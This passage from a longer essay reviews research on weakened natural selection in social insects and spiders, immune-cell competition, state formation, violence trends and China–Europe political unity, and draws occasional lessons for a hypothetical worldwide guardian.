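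Weak selection leaves a trace in the genome. In eyelid skin, an excess of protein-changing mutations was a sign that mutant clones were spreading, but over millions of years selection removes most such mutations because they are harmful. Biologists measure this with dN/dS, the rate of protein-changing mutations that persist divided by the rate of silent ones. A ratio of 0.1 means, roughly, that selection has removed 90% of the protein-changing mutations. If the ratio is higher but still well below 1, selection has usually been weaker.

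In *Population genomics of eusocial insects* (2014), Romiguier and colleagues used this kind of measure to study four insect species that live in colonies with a reproductive division of labour. They found very little genetic variation and a high proportion of protein-changing mutations. In both respects the four species were more like vertebrates than like solitary insects. According to *Reference-Free Population Genomics from Next-Generation Transcriptome Data and the Vertebrate–Invertebrate Gap*, fruit flies are about 20 times as genetically variable as humans, and selection removes their harmful mutations more efficiently. Romiguier and colleagues point out that colonies, like large animals, can also weigh several kilograms, start to reproduce only after several years and live for decades.

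Later studies mostly agree. Roux, Ha and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of social complexity on the efficacy of natural selection*, compared six termites with 60 other insects, mainly cockroaches. The average dN/dS was 0.107 in the termites and 0.0675 in the others, and the ranges did not overlap. Selection was weaker in termites for about 32% of the genes tested and stronger for fewer than 1%. In a second set of 68 termite species, dN/dS was higher in those with larger colonies and fully sterile workers. Ewart, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Pervasive relaxed selection in termite genomes*, also found that silent mutations build up more slowly in termites than in cockroaches, possibly because termites have longer generations.

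But colony life may not be the original cause of weaker selection. In *Relaxation of purifying selection suggests low effective population size in eusocial Hymenoptera*, Weyna and Romiguier (2021) compared 169 species of bees, wasps, ants and their relatives. Selection was weaker in ants and social wasps than in most solitary species, but it was weakest in bees, and it was no stronger in solitary bees than in social ones. Weyna and Romiguier suggest that bees have small effective populations because each mother puts so much work into each of her few offspring. Roux and colleagues found something similar in a wood-eating cockroach closely related to termites, in which both parents care for the young. Its dN/dS was 0.0905, between the average for termites and the average for other insects. Some lineages may therefore have lost part of their adaptability before they formed colonies.

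Weaker removal of harmful mutations doesn't prove that useful ones spread more slowly, but there is some direct evidence that they do. *Genomic Signature of Kin Selection in an Ant with Obligately Sterile Workers* estimates that selection for useful changes accounts for 21% of the protein differences that have built up in the pharaoh ant, compared with about 50% in fruit flies. But Roux and colleagues cite work on bees in which social lineages had more bursts of useful change than solitary ones. This may be because a genome with more harmful mutations offers more opportunities for later mutations to compensate for them.

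### Why the parts rarely go back

Even if living in a group makes adaptation harder, the parts may not easily return to living alone when conditions change. The biologists Eric Libby and William Ratcliff call one obstacle a ratchet, because traits that help a group often harm a part that leaves it, and such traits accumulate.

Snowflake yeast shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conditions change so that single cells grow 10% faster than clusters. In a newly evolved cluster, a mutation that makes the cells separate again will spread. But if the clusters have already evolved a high rate of programmed cell death, which helps their branches break off, cells that leave will still die at that rate without getting any benefit from it. If this reduces their growth by 15%, they will grow at 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 times the rate of the clusters, so selection will keep the cells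 together. The lineage could lose the cell-death trait first, but that would harm the clusters while the cells were still in them. A return to single cells is still possible with one such trait, but becomes very unlikely with dozens.

In some termite species, workers are immature insects that can still become breeders, while in others, "true workers" are sterile for life. Roux and colleagues note that the species with true workers are concentrated in one branch of the termite family tree, which suggests that the trait rarely disappears once it has evolved. Parts sometimes escape from a whole, as transmissible cancers did, but those cancers survive only as parasites of other bodies.

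This process doesn't require anything to stop the parts from leaving. A guardian could similarly become permanent without forcing anyone to keep it, if people gave up the skills and institutions they would need to manage without it.

### Social spiders

The clearest evidence that group life can doom a lineage comes from spiders. A few species live in shared nests, where they build webs, catch prey and raise young together. Unlike ants and termites, they have no sterile castes. Young spiders no longer leave the nest before mating, so brothers mate with sisters, generation after generation. Most offspring are female, and only some females breed. All of this reduces the effective population size.

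Ma, Schierup and colleagues (2025), in *The genomic consequences and persistence of sociality in spiders*, studied three species of *Stegodyphus* that became social independently. In each, the effective population size fell from more than 300,000 to roughly 50,000 or fewer within the past 900,000 years. The researchers also used dN/dS to estimate when selection weakened. One of the species, *S. mimosarum*, separated from its closest non-social relative about 1.78 million years ago. The relative's dN/dS is 0.0927. Two long-isolated populations of *S. mimosarum*, whose differences arose after the species became social, give a ratio of 0.3043. The average for *S. mimosarum* since it separated from its relative is 0.1259. If the species was social for a fraction *f* of that time, then

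0.0927(1 − *f*) + 0.3043*f* = 0.1259

This makes *f* about 15.7%, or 279,000 years. The same method gives 260,000 and 119,000 years for the other two species. The change probably happened gradually, so these dates are closer to the end of the transition than to its beginning.

In *Loss of genetic variability in social spiders*, Agnarsson, Avilés and Maddison (2012) also found low variation in social species of another genus, *Anelosimus*. These species had less than 10% of the variation of their outbreeding relatives in the one nuclear gene the researchers compared. The researchers estimate that most of these species became social between 100,000 and 2 million years ago.

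Spiders have become social at least 23 times, but only about 23 of the more than 52,000 living species are social, so almost every origin has left a single species. If social lineages usually lasted, some should by now have split into many species, as ants did. Ma and colleagues infer that social spider lineages seldom survive for more than a million years. The evidence is indirect, since nobody has watched such a lineage go extinct, but it is unlikely that so many separate lineages all became social only recently.

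Why they die out is less clear. Ma and colleagues doubt that harmful mutations could accumulate fast enough to kill them off in a few hundred thousand years. The spiders may instead run out of males, perhaps because of a meiotic driver on an X chromosome. Selection normally favours genes that suppress such a driver, but a nest of inbreeding spiders needs few males, so there may be nothing to stop it. Of the three species compared, the one that has been social longest has only 9% males, but three species are too few to establish a trend. Disease could also be the cause, since nest mates are almost identical genetically. *Exploring changes in social spider DNA methylation profiles in all cytosine contexts* reports that nests of one species tend to have high bacterial loads shortly before they die out.

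### Slower adaptation without extinction

Ants and termites have done far better, as these ages from Ma and colleagues show.

| Group | Usual mating | Approximate age of the oldest social lineages |
|---|---|---|
| Social spiders studied by Ma and colleagues | Within the nest | Under 300,000 years |
| Social thrips | Mostly between siblings | 10 million years |
| Termites | Outside the colony | 130 million years |
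| Ants | Outside the colony | 140–168 million years |

Ants are among the most ecologically dominant animals on land, even though most of them never reproduce. Animals as a group are much older than ants, and they too have far smaller effective populations than most microbes. This pattern suggests that inbreeding is more dangerous than having few breeders. A young ant queen usually leaves home and mates with males from other colonies, which keeps the species' genes mixing.

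Many social bees, wasps and ants also reshuffle their genes unusually often when they make eggs. *Recombination, chromosome number and eusociality in the Hymenoptera* discusses the idea that this compensates for small effective populations, since reshuffling helps selection separate useful mutations from harmful ones. But frequent reshuffling can't be essential for social insects, because *Unexpectedly low recombination rates and presence of hotspots in termite genomes* (2025) found no such increase in two termite species.

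A species that adapts slowly may still be good at surviving. A colony can store food, repair its nest and replace dead workers, so it can survive a drought that would kill a solitary insect, without genetic change. Slow adaptation becomes fatal only when conditions change too much for these defences and too fast for selection. Researchers haven't shown that this happens, even in the spiders.

People adapt mostly by learning, so these genetic estimates are a poor guide to how fast a civilization under a guardian would change. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether states innovate less without rivals. Mating outside the colony is a more useful comparison, because a worldwide whole would have no outsiders to exchange anything with and would have to keep enough variety within itself.

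### Competition inside the immune system

Some bacteria divide in less than an hour, while people take decades to reproduce, so human genes cannot evolve fast enough to match each new strain. Vertebrates solve this problem by letting some of their own cells evolve.

Müller, de Boer and colleagues (2018) point out how unusual this is in *An evolutionary perspective on the systems of adaptive immunity*. The transitions to bodies and colonies suppressed selection among the parts, but the vertebrate immune system reopens it in a "controlled arena" for the good of the body. Müller and colleagues want to add the origin of this system to the list of major transitions. It would not count under the narrower definition, because no independent organisms joined together, but it shows that a whole can benefit from competition among its parts.

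The competitors are B cells, which make antibodies. Each B cell carries its own version of an antibody on its surface, built by randomly combining gene segments. When an infection or vaccine arrives, B cells whose antibodies bind to it even weakly gather in germinal centres, small temporary sites in the lymph nodes and spleen. In one zone of a germinal centre, they divide and mutate their antibody genes. In the other, they compete to pick up pieces of the microbe or vaccine and show them to helper T cells. B cells that bind better pick up more, get more help, and return to the first zone to divide and mutate again. *Apoptotic Quality Control of Cellular Competence Limits Cryptic Germinal Center B Cell States* describes how cells that get too little help die and scavenger cells clear them away.

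The antibody genes mutate about once per 1,000 DNA letters each time a cell divides, around a million times the normal rate. The parts of these genes that determine binding are about 700 letters long, so each new cell gets 0.7 mutations there on average. Far more of these mutations harm the antibody than improve it. Yet a very successful B cell can divide many times without being tested again, and its descendants can take over a germinal centre of 2,000 cells within days. What stops mutations from ruining the antibody that made the cell successful?

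Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, found that the cells largely stop mutating during these bursts. For one of the two antibody genes, the usual mutation rate gives each new cell about a two-thirds chance of escaping mutation. At that rate, only about 18 of the 1,024 descendants produced by ten divisions, or (2/3)¹⁰ of them, would still have the original version. The researchers examined 12 germinal centres in mice, 17 or 21 days after immunisation, in which one cell's descendants had taken over. On average, 32% of the sequenced cells from the dominant lineage still had the most common version, which was probably the founder's. When they forced B cells into a burst, mutation stopped for about two days and then resumed. They suggest that antibody genes mutate during a brief resting phase, which cells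 in a burst skip until their last division.

The body controls where its B cells compete, when they mutate and what they must do to win. It also limits the reward, because a successful B cell can multiply and live for years but cannot enter the germ line. These controls evolved through selection among bodies over many generations, but a guardian that allowed similar competition would have to get its rules right by design.

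Even these controls sometimes fail. Most lymphomas are cancers of B cells, and many start in cells that are in a germinal centre or have passed through one. The enzyme that mutates antibody genes sometimes damages other genes or breaks a chromosome. In Burkitt lymphoma, a very fast-growing cancer, a rearranged chromosome typically puts a growth-promoting gene next to DNA that keeps antibody genes active. Other mutations then let the cells divide more than they should. Pae and colleagues studied one of these mutations in mice and estimated that, ten days after immunisation, germinal-centre cells with the mutation had gone through 13.5 of these untested divisions, compared with 8.1 in normal cells.

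The benefit is still much greater than the harm. Children born without working B and T cells usually die of infections within a few years if untreated, while most people never develop a lymphoma. But such a system seems hard to evolve. Müller and colleagues argue that it may have originated only once, in a common ancestor of all living vertebrates. Some invertebrates also produce a great variety of immune molecules, so the researchers think the difficult step was evolving controls that let the winning cells multiply safely.

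## States: suppressing violence among people

States limit competition among their parts mainly by stopping people from killing and robbing one another. According to one theory, states owe much of their internal order to competition with rivals, as bodies and insect colonies do. Other theories give more weight to crops that rulers could tax, or to canals that no family could dig alone.

### How the first states formed

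The anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970 that states grew out of wars over farmland that people could not easily leave. A defeated village in a large forest can move away, but in the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, with desert on either side, the losers had to stay and submit. Repeated conquests there built chiefdoms and then kingdoms. The sociologist Charles Tilly described a later version of this process in Europe, where rulers who wanted to win wars had to raise taxes and disarm their rivals at home. He compared these rulers to racketeers because they charged people for protection from dangers that included the rulers themselves.

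*The Origins of States* summarises recent work by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who found that states emerged faster and more often where land was rich and leaving was hard. This fits Carneiro's point about escape, although in their account cooperation arises under the same conditions as conflict.

In *The origin of the state*, Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue instead that states arose because people came to depend on food that others could take, not because farming produced a surplus. A cereal crop ripens all at once and has to last for months, so it is stored where a tax collector can seize it. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until a family wants to eat it, and it rots soon after harvest. In data on about 1,250 mostly pre-industrial societies, they used the local advantage of cereals over roots to predict which crop each society grew. They found that growing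 cereals led to more levels of political authority. Societies that relied on roots had about as few levels as those that did not farm, and the productivity of the land had no detectable effect of its own.

Stored grain also attracts bandits. In a model by Mayshar and colleagues, people without a state turn to banditry until it yields no more than foraging. If a ruler can afford to drive off the bandits, the ruler taxes the grain instead. The ruler cares only about revenue, but farmers are still better off because the ruler commits to a tax rate low enough to make growing grain worthwhile. Like Frank's policed groups, they gain more from order than they give up for it. But this assumes that the ruler keeps to the promised rate, and Mayshar and colleagues have no data on bandits.

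In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) mapped 868 cultures onto a family tree of languages to infer which traits came first. They inferred that growing grain most likely preceded states, while intensive farming was as likely to result from states as to cause them.

In southern Iraq, by contrast, people seem to have formed governments because they needed them. Around 2850 BCE, a river broke through its banks and changed course within weeks, leaving some farmland dry. Farmers could bring the water back only with long canals, which required several communities to cooperate. If states existed mainly to extract wealth, they should have formed where the land was still wet and productive. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) divides the region into five-kilometre squares and compares those that lost the river with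 those whose access to water did not change.

| Effect of losing the river | Increase | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Square belongs to a state | 14 percentage points | 6% |
| Canal irrigates the square | 12 percentage points | Not given |
| Nearest city builds a defensive wall | 11 percentage points | 14% |

Records of tribute also became twice as likely in the nearest city. This is good evidence that cooperation mattered, though the walls suggest that people also feared attack. The new governments had no direct authority over individuals and worked through the heads of extended families, who carried out collective decisions and collected tribute from their own people. Allen and colleagues accept that later rulers could use the power of the state to repress or exploit the people it was meant to serve.

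### War and the growth of large states

Early states were small, and a separate cause, war, may explain why some grew into empires. Turchin, Currie and colleagues tested this idea in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (2013) by simulating Africa, Europe and Asia as a grid of squares 100 kilometres wide. At the start, each farming square is an independent society. Societies can have "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions, such as a professional bureaucracy, that help very large groups cooperate but take a lot of resources to maintain. Without war, societies lose these traits much more often than they gain them.

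Societies in the simulation also attack their neighbours. Larger societies and those with more ultrasocial traits are more likely to win, and a conquered square may adopt the victor's traits. Better military technology makes this adoption more likely. The technology starts at the edge of the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where nomads first fought on horseback, and spreads outwards. The simulation has the same structure as the example of sharers and takers, except that conquest can spread an institution even if the people who have it don't have more children.

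The researchers compared the simulation's results with maps of states larger than about 100,000 square kilometres between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. With 2,647 farming squares in each of three eras, they had 7,941 data points. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in how often large states occupied each square, but only 16% when the researchers removed the effect of spreading military technology. Neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire, so the test is less demanding than the number of data points suggests, but the difference is still impressive.

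In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) then tested rival theories against records of 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE, in the historical database Seshat. They tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 possible causes to see which predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government a century later. The arrival of iron weapons and cavalry was by far the strongest predictor. Military technology in general, how productive farming was and how long ago it began were also predictors. The data did not support irrigation, public works, trade, grain or belief in moralising gods as causes.

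Their fitted equation for size is

*S*′ = −0.24 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*² + 0.10*A* + 0.00002*L* + 0.16*M*

*S* is a society's size now and *S*′ is its size a century later, both on a scale where one point means a tenfold difference. *A* is the harvest in tons per hectare, and *L* is the number of years since farming began. *M* is 0 before iron and cavalry arrive and 2 once both have. With a harvest of one ton per hectare and 5,000 years of farming, size settles at about 4.8 without iron and cavalry and 6.1 with both. Iron and cavalry would therefore make societies roughly 20 times larger, but this figure is very approximate because the published coefficients are rounded.

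Weapons are only a proxy for the intensity of war, and iron tools also improved harvests. The analysis measures how societies grew, not how the first states began, which may be why grain and irrigation are poor predictors here but good ones in the studies by Mayshar, Allen and their colleagues. The evidence suggests that several causes could produce a small state, while war was the main pressure favouring large ones. If so, a guardian without rivals would lack the pressure that helped create and maintain the institutions of large societies.

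### Violence before and under states

War between states can coexist with peace inside them. In *Violence Trends in the Ancient Middle East between 12,000 and 400 BCE*, Baten, Benati and Sołtysiak (2023) investigated whether early states reduced violence. They collected data on weapon wounds and skull injuries in 3,539 skeletons of people aged 15 or over. They included skull injuries only if they were above the line where a hat brim would sit, because accidents more often damage the area below it. They found such injuries in 323 people (9.1%).

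Violence peaked in the Copper Age, when the first cities and proto-states were forming. It fell during the Early and Middle Bronze Age, as states acquired courts, written laws and stronger administrations. Baten and colleagues conclude that violence rose again in the Late Bronze and Iron Ages, amid drought, collapsing states and expanding empires. The last column of the table gives their estimates, adjusted for region and type of site. The scale is logarithmic, and negative numbers mean less violence than in the Copper Age.

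| Period | Dates (BCE) | Skeletons | From Iran | Adjusted difference from the Copper Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesolithic and Neolithic | 12,000–4500 | 1,186 | 15 | −1.3 |
| Copper Age | 4500–3300 | 581 | 127 | 0 |
| Early Bronze Age | 3300–2000 | 1,175 | 2 | −0.8 |
| Middle Bronze Age | 2000–1550 | 199 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Late Bronze Age | 1550–1200 | 65 | 0 | +0.7, not statistically significant |
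| Iron Age | 1200–400 | 333 | 209 | −1.1 |

The sample is spread very unevenly across regions and periods. Iran had the highest injury rate of the four regions, at 18.6%, but supplied almost no Bronze Age skeletons and most of the Iron Age ones. After the adjustment, the Iron Age looks no more violent than the Early Bronze Age, so the later rise is doubtful. The earlier fall is more convincing because it remains after the adjustment. But in Turkey, which supplied two-thirds of the skeletons, the drop from the Copper Age to the Early Bronze Age was not statistically significant. Bones also don't show wounds that damaged only soft tissue, and soldiers who died on distant campaigns may not be in any of the cemeteries.

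Life without a state could be violent too. *Conflict, violence, and warfare among early farmers in Northwestern Europe* reports skull injuries in an average of 10.9% of 2,363 Neolithic Europeans, though some may have been accidental. *Violence in fishing, hunting, and gathering societies of the Atacama Desert coast* links constant violence in small communities in northern Chile to their lack of a strong central government over 10,000 years. But if no state ever governed these communities, their history can't show how a state would have affected the violence. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions over 10,000 years* favours the explanation in its title, based on data from 7,983 adults in the central Andes. In the Middle East, however, Baten and colleagues found no strong link between violence and either drought or population size.

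Written records show a clearer trend for later periods. The criminologist Manuel Eisner combined local studies of coroners' and court records from several parts of Europe. He estimated that homicides fell from roughly 30 or 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about one in the mid-twentieth century. Medieval figures often come from a few towns whose populations historians can only estimate, and better medicine now saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, but these problems are unlikely to account for a thirtyfold decline. The state's contribution is harder to determine, because trade, literacy and manners were changing at the same time.

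Homicide statistics also leave out most of the violence that states commit. Governments killed many millions of their own subjects in the twentieth century, and the wars between them killed many millions more. In the ancient Middle East, skeletons from royal tombs had unusually many injuries, and some of those tombs held sacrificed servants. Assyrian rulers deported whole populations. *The Origins of States* criticises theories that omit the capture of slaves and concubines by early states.

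However, states do not seem to be consistently more brutal in war than other societies. Basava (2025) compared 73 societies in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies* and found little or no evidence that a society's population size or degree of government centralisation predicted how indiscriminately it killed.

The evidence supports the fairly narrow claim that capable states can greatly reduce killing among their own people. The Copper Age peak in violence suggests that the early stages of building an authority may be more dangerous than having no authority or an effective one. A guardian over civilization might have to pass through such a stage.

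### Police in Swiss cantons

If people respond to policing as Frank's theory predicts, less closely related groups should need more of it. Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for this pattern in Switzerland's 26 cantons, which run their own police forces under a common criminal code. He had no data on relatedness, so he built an index of similarity, which is higher in cantons with fewer people and a smaller proportion of foreigners.

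The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden had 15,700 people in 2009, 10% of them foreign. It spent about 240 Swiss francs per person on police and recorded 27 crimes per 1,000 people. The canton of Basel-Stadt had 187,900 people, 31.5% of them foreign. It spent about 770 francs per person on police and recorded 109 crimes per 1,000 people. Across all the cantons, similarity correlated with crime at −0.81, after controlling for police spending, and with police spending at −0.54.

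The theory also predicts that policing reduces crime, but cantons with more policing had more crime (correlation 0.70). Kümmerli attributes this to cantons hiring more police in response to crime, and therefore looked at changes between 2005 and 2007. In the 16 cantons that increased police spending, crime fell by an average of 3.6 offences per 1,000 people. In the six that reduced it, crime rose by an average of 1.8, with an uncertainty of 2.3.

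Kümmerli's claim that this fully supports the theory seems too strong. His index partly measures how urban a canton is. Cities have more to steal, and they attract commuters and visitors, who can commit or suffer crimes but aren't counted as residents. He suggests that people may treat similarity as a cue of kinship, or may behave better in small communities because their reputations matter more there. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They do fit other research he cites, in which more policing generally reduced crime, but that is better evidence that police are useful than that evolutionary theory explains them.

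### Is a state a completed transition?

The biologist David Sloan Wilson thinks human evolution was a major transition, but he places it long before states. In *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (Prosocial World, 2022), he writes that early humans became able to throw stones accurately, which let group members join forces against a bully. Once nobody could dominate, people gained most by helping their group succeed, and language and shared learning could evolve. Farming and competition between cultures later made societies much larger. Wilson calls the transition incomplete and human groups "crude superorganisms", a phrase he takes from Peter Richerson, who studies cultural evolution.

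Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2021 that a transition is still under way and that culture is driving it. Skills and institutions can change much faster than genes, and they belong to groups more than genes do. For example, a woman who needs a caesarean section survives because her society has surgeons and hospitals, regardless of her genes. As people depend more on skills and institutions, their success depends more on the group and less on their own genes.

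Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looked for signs of a transition in the archaeological and historical record of the past 12,000 years. The largest political units grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion, work became highly specialised, and people became almost inseparable from society as early as the city-states of Mesopotamia. This is the best evidence that people resemble parts of a whole. But a person who depends on society does not necessarily depend on a particular state. People can move from one state to another, and in 2009 almost 39% of the people in the canton of Geneva were foreigners. Very few animal cells survive a move from one body to another. The exceptions include transmissible cancers and cells that pass between a mother and her fetus.

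Reproduction is the greatest obstacle to calling a state a completed transition. Unlike most honeybee workers, people in a state have children. States themselves rarely reproduce. They sometimes split or found colonies, but they have usually grown by absorbing people from elsewhere, and they do not pass through a bottleneck that makes their citizens close relatives. The narrower definition of a transition therefore excludes them. Waring and Wood could reply that cultural inheritance does not need biological offspring, but they would then be describing a different kind of change from the one that produced bodies.

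The parts of a state can also outlive it. After the Roman Empire collapsed, parts of western Europe gradually lost the empire's professional bureaucracy and education system, but people went on living there under smaller governments. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have become simpler many times, though they have become more complex even more often. In southern Iraq, farmers who lost their water could often become nomads instead of building a state. States hold people much less firmly than the ratchet holds cells in a body.

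Stearns's description of humans as stalled partway therefore seems right about how far the transition has gone, but as Okasha pointed out, it is less clear that there is anywhere further to go. An incomplete transition also protects people, because they are not at the mercy of a bad government if they can leave or overthrow it. A guardian that completed the transition would remove that protection.

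### Corruption, organised crime and coups

The cheaters in a state usually gain money or power, not extra children, so they are cheaters only in a looser sense than a selfish gene or an egg-laying worker insect, but much of the logic is the same. An official who takes bribes profits from public trust in the office, and would profit less if every official took them. Turchin and colleagues (2013) describe how a society of many ethnic groups benefits when people trust outsiders, but that trust also makes it vulnerable to ethnic mafias whose members cooperate only with one another.

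A mafia may also copy the state by collecting its own taxes, settling disputes and punishing people who disobey, so it competes with the government as well as exploiting it. Tilly's comparison of rulers with racketeers also applies in reverse, since a gang that defeated all its rivals and kept its promises would be hard to distinguish from a primitive state.

In a coup, some of the people who protect the state seize it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. A coup resembles a lymphoma, which grows from the immune cells that defend the body. An army strong enough to defend a country is usually strong enough to take it over. Some rulers respond by dividing their forces into units that watch one another, but this mutual policing can make the army worse at fighting wars.

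In *Blueprint for the Global Village*, Wilson and Hessen (2014) compare badly run nations to patients with cancer. Their main contrast is between two oil producers, Norway and Equatorial Guinea. Norway saves its oil wealth in a fund for present and future generations. In Equatorial Guinea, almost all the oil income went to the president and his close relatives, while 77% of the rest of the population lived on less than two dollars a day. As in a tumour, a small group took resources that the rest depended on, and the safeguards that should have stopped it failed.

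But in this case the supposed cancer was the government. The president, Teodoro Obiang, had come to power in 1979 by overthrowing his uncle, whose regime had murdered thousands of people. Neither "cancer" nor "cure" fully describes that coup, because it removed a terrible ruler but installed another who exploited the country.

The comparison with cancer fails here because a body and a state need different standards of success. Biologists can call a cell a cheater because it reduces the body's reproduction, without considering whether the cell was justified. A state is supposed to serve the people in it, so harming the state is not always wrong. South Africa imprisoned Nelson Mandela for sabotage, but he was fighting a government that denied most of its people the vote. Rulers have also called their opponents tumours or parasites to justify killing them.

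Some people who break rules for their own benefit do little harm, and a few expose rules that should change, so Wilson and Hessen overstate their case when they call the unregulated pursuit of self-interest "cancerous at all scales." A guardian would need to distinguish criminals from justified rebels, and its own interests would make it a poor judge of anyone who rebelled against it. Many states try to deal with this problem through elections and independent courts, which let people remove or restrain a ruler without a rebellion, but cells have no comparable way to replace the body that controls them.

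## Unified empires and rival states: does ending rivalry slow innovation?

Competition from neighbours checks bad government, as do rebellions, courts and elections, because a badly run state can lose its most talented people, its trade or its territory to another state. A worldwide guardian would have no neighbours, and no state has ever been in that position. The nearest historical test is to compare China, which usually had one government, with Europe, which has had many since the fall of Rome.

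In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) report that a single authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the first 1,800 years AD. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300. China was ahead of Europe in metallurgy, shipbuilding and many other fields, often by centuries, yet the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions began in Europe. Joseph Needham, a historian of Chinese science, spent decades asking why, and one popular answer is that Europe's states had to compete with each other.

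### The case for rivalry

The historians Eric Jones, Joel Mokyr and Walter Scheidel have defended versions of this answer. Part of their argument is that a thinker in trouble with one ruler could cross a border, as Thomas Hobbes did when he left England for Paris in 1640. He wrote *Leviathan* there and returned to England after offending his hosts.

Rulers were also rival patrons. The king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, but the Spanish monarchs eventually agreed. When the Ming court gave up its ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other Chinese court existed to take them over. States also copied more successful neighbours, partly because those that fell behind could lose the next war. Peter the Great of Russia worked in a Dutch shipyard in 1697 and later built a navy that fought Sweden.

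Mokyr emphasises that Europe's divisions created a competitive market for ideas. This market also needed a shared scholarly culture, in which scholars in different countries wrote to one another in Latin and read the same books. Scheidel puts more weight on the fact that no ruler could stop innovation across the whole continent, and on military competition, which pushed rulers to improve their institutions.

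### Why China united and Europe did not

Two studies suggest that China's unity had mostly geographical causes. If technological stagnation had caused it instead, the comparison would be little help in judging how unity affects technology.

Ko and colleagues divided the years from 220 BCE to 1839 into decades, and recorded for each whether China had one government and how often steppe nomads attacked it. Each additional attack was associated with a chance of unity 1.2 percentage points lower in the same decade but almost 2 points higher in the next, a net gain of about 0.8 points. Because unity tended to persist from one decade to the next, the gain grows to 6.3 points in the long run. A second method put the long-run gain at 8.3 points. The effect is large, since China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade.

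Their explanation is that a severe threat from one direction favours a single large state that can maintain strong frontier defences. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which one distant capital could not handle well. This also means that unified China still had a rival. This outside enemy helped to hold it together, as Turchin and colleagues' work on steppe warfare would suggest.

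In *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023), Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues simulated the growth of states on a map of 65,641 hexagonal cells. Every cell starts as an independent state in 1000 BCE. In each five-year step, wars are more likely to break out where farmland is productive, and states with more resources are more likely to win and annex territory. Mountains, heat and cold make conquest harder, and border cells sometimes break away. The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, up to 1500 CE.

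The researchers measured unity by squaring each state's share of a region's territory and summing the squares. A region with one state scores 1, and a region divided equally among five states scores 0.2. On average, China passed 0.5 after about 1,500 years and was close to 1 by the end, while Europe was still at about 0.2. They then changed the map to find out why the two regions differed.

| Version of the simulation | Result |
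|---|---|
| Actual obstacles and farmland | China unifies; Europe stays divided |
| No obstacles to conquest | China unifies first; Europe follows some centuries later |
| Equally productive farmland everywhere | Almost the same as with the actual map |
| No obstacles and equal farmland | China and Europe unify at a similar pace |

Critics of the geographical explanation point out that China is more mountainous than Europe. About 33% of its traditional farming region lies above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues reply that the location of the mountains matters more than their total area. The Alps and Pyrenees separate Italy and Spain from France, whereas most of China's mountains lie outside the northern plain from which its early rulers expanded.

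Neither study measures innovation. Their findings make it less likely that stagnation caused China's unity, but geography may also have affected technology other than through political unity. For example, a long, indented coastline makes both conquest and isolation harder.

### What unity cost and saved

Ko and colleagues do measure other consequences of unity, including lower taxes. In 1750, governments collected the equivalent of 11.8 grams of silver per person in China and an average of 58 grams in Europe, where many states each had to pay for their own defence. The researchers argue that lower taxes helped China's population grow faster in peacetime.

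But when a unified China failed, the whole country suffered. By rough estimates, five wars in China before 1750 each killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. Between 1223 and 1292, around the time of the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by about a third. It may have fallen by another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed. After the fall of Rome, only the Black Death caused a comparable drop in population across Europe.

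Ko and colleagues suggest that these disasters may have helped to hold back Chinese technology, and they offer this in addition to the argument that division encouraged innovation. Where most technical knowledge is in people's heads, it grows slowly with the population but disappears quickly when large numbers die. If this conjecture is right, part of Europe's advantage was that it never lost everything at once, and a guardian that prevented such catastrophes could remove one disadvantage of unity. If the guardian itself collapsed, however, there might be no unaffected region left from which to recover.

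### Counting Chinese inventions

The economist Yasheng Huang has tried to test the effect of unity within China, which avoids some of the problems of comparing two continents. China's history includes enough periods of both unity and division to make this possible. *China Was Never an Empire of the Mind*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, notes that the country was divided for more than half of the millennium before the Sui dynasty reunited it in the sixth century.

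Huang and his collaborators spent six years building a database of more than 10,000 inventions from Needham's volumes and the work of Chinese historians, covering the fifth century BCE to the end of the nineteenth century. They divided the number of inventions in each period by the population. In *Autocracy and Stagnation*, a ChinaTalk interview, Huang says that inventiveness peaked between 220 and 581, when rival kingdoms divided China, and that this remains true when major inventions are given more weight. *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), a summary of the project from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, dates the start of a substantial decline to the late sixth century, about a thousand years earlier than most historians do.

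The finding is interesting, but it is based on inventions per person and so depends on uncertain census figures. Ko and colleagues cite official records in which the population falls from more than 50 million to 7 million in the third century, partly because officials lost track of people. They also cite a more careful estimate of 23 million. If the population fell from 50 million to 23 million and the number of inventions stayed the same, inventions per person would more than double without anyone becoming more inventive. With the official figure, the rise would be sevenfold.

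The dates also fit the theory less well when Huang uses broader periods. *Lessons of History* (2023), a lecture summary from Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, describes a peak era from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE. China was a unified empire under the Qin and Han dynasties for more than four of those ten centuries.

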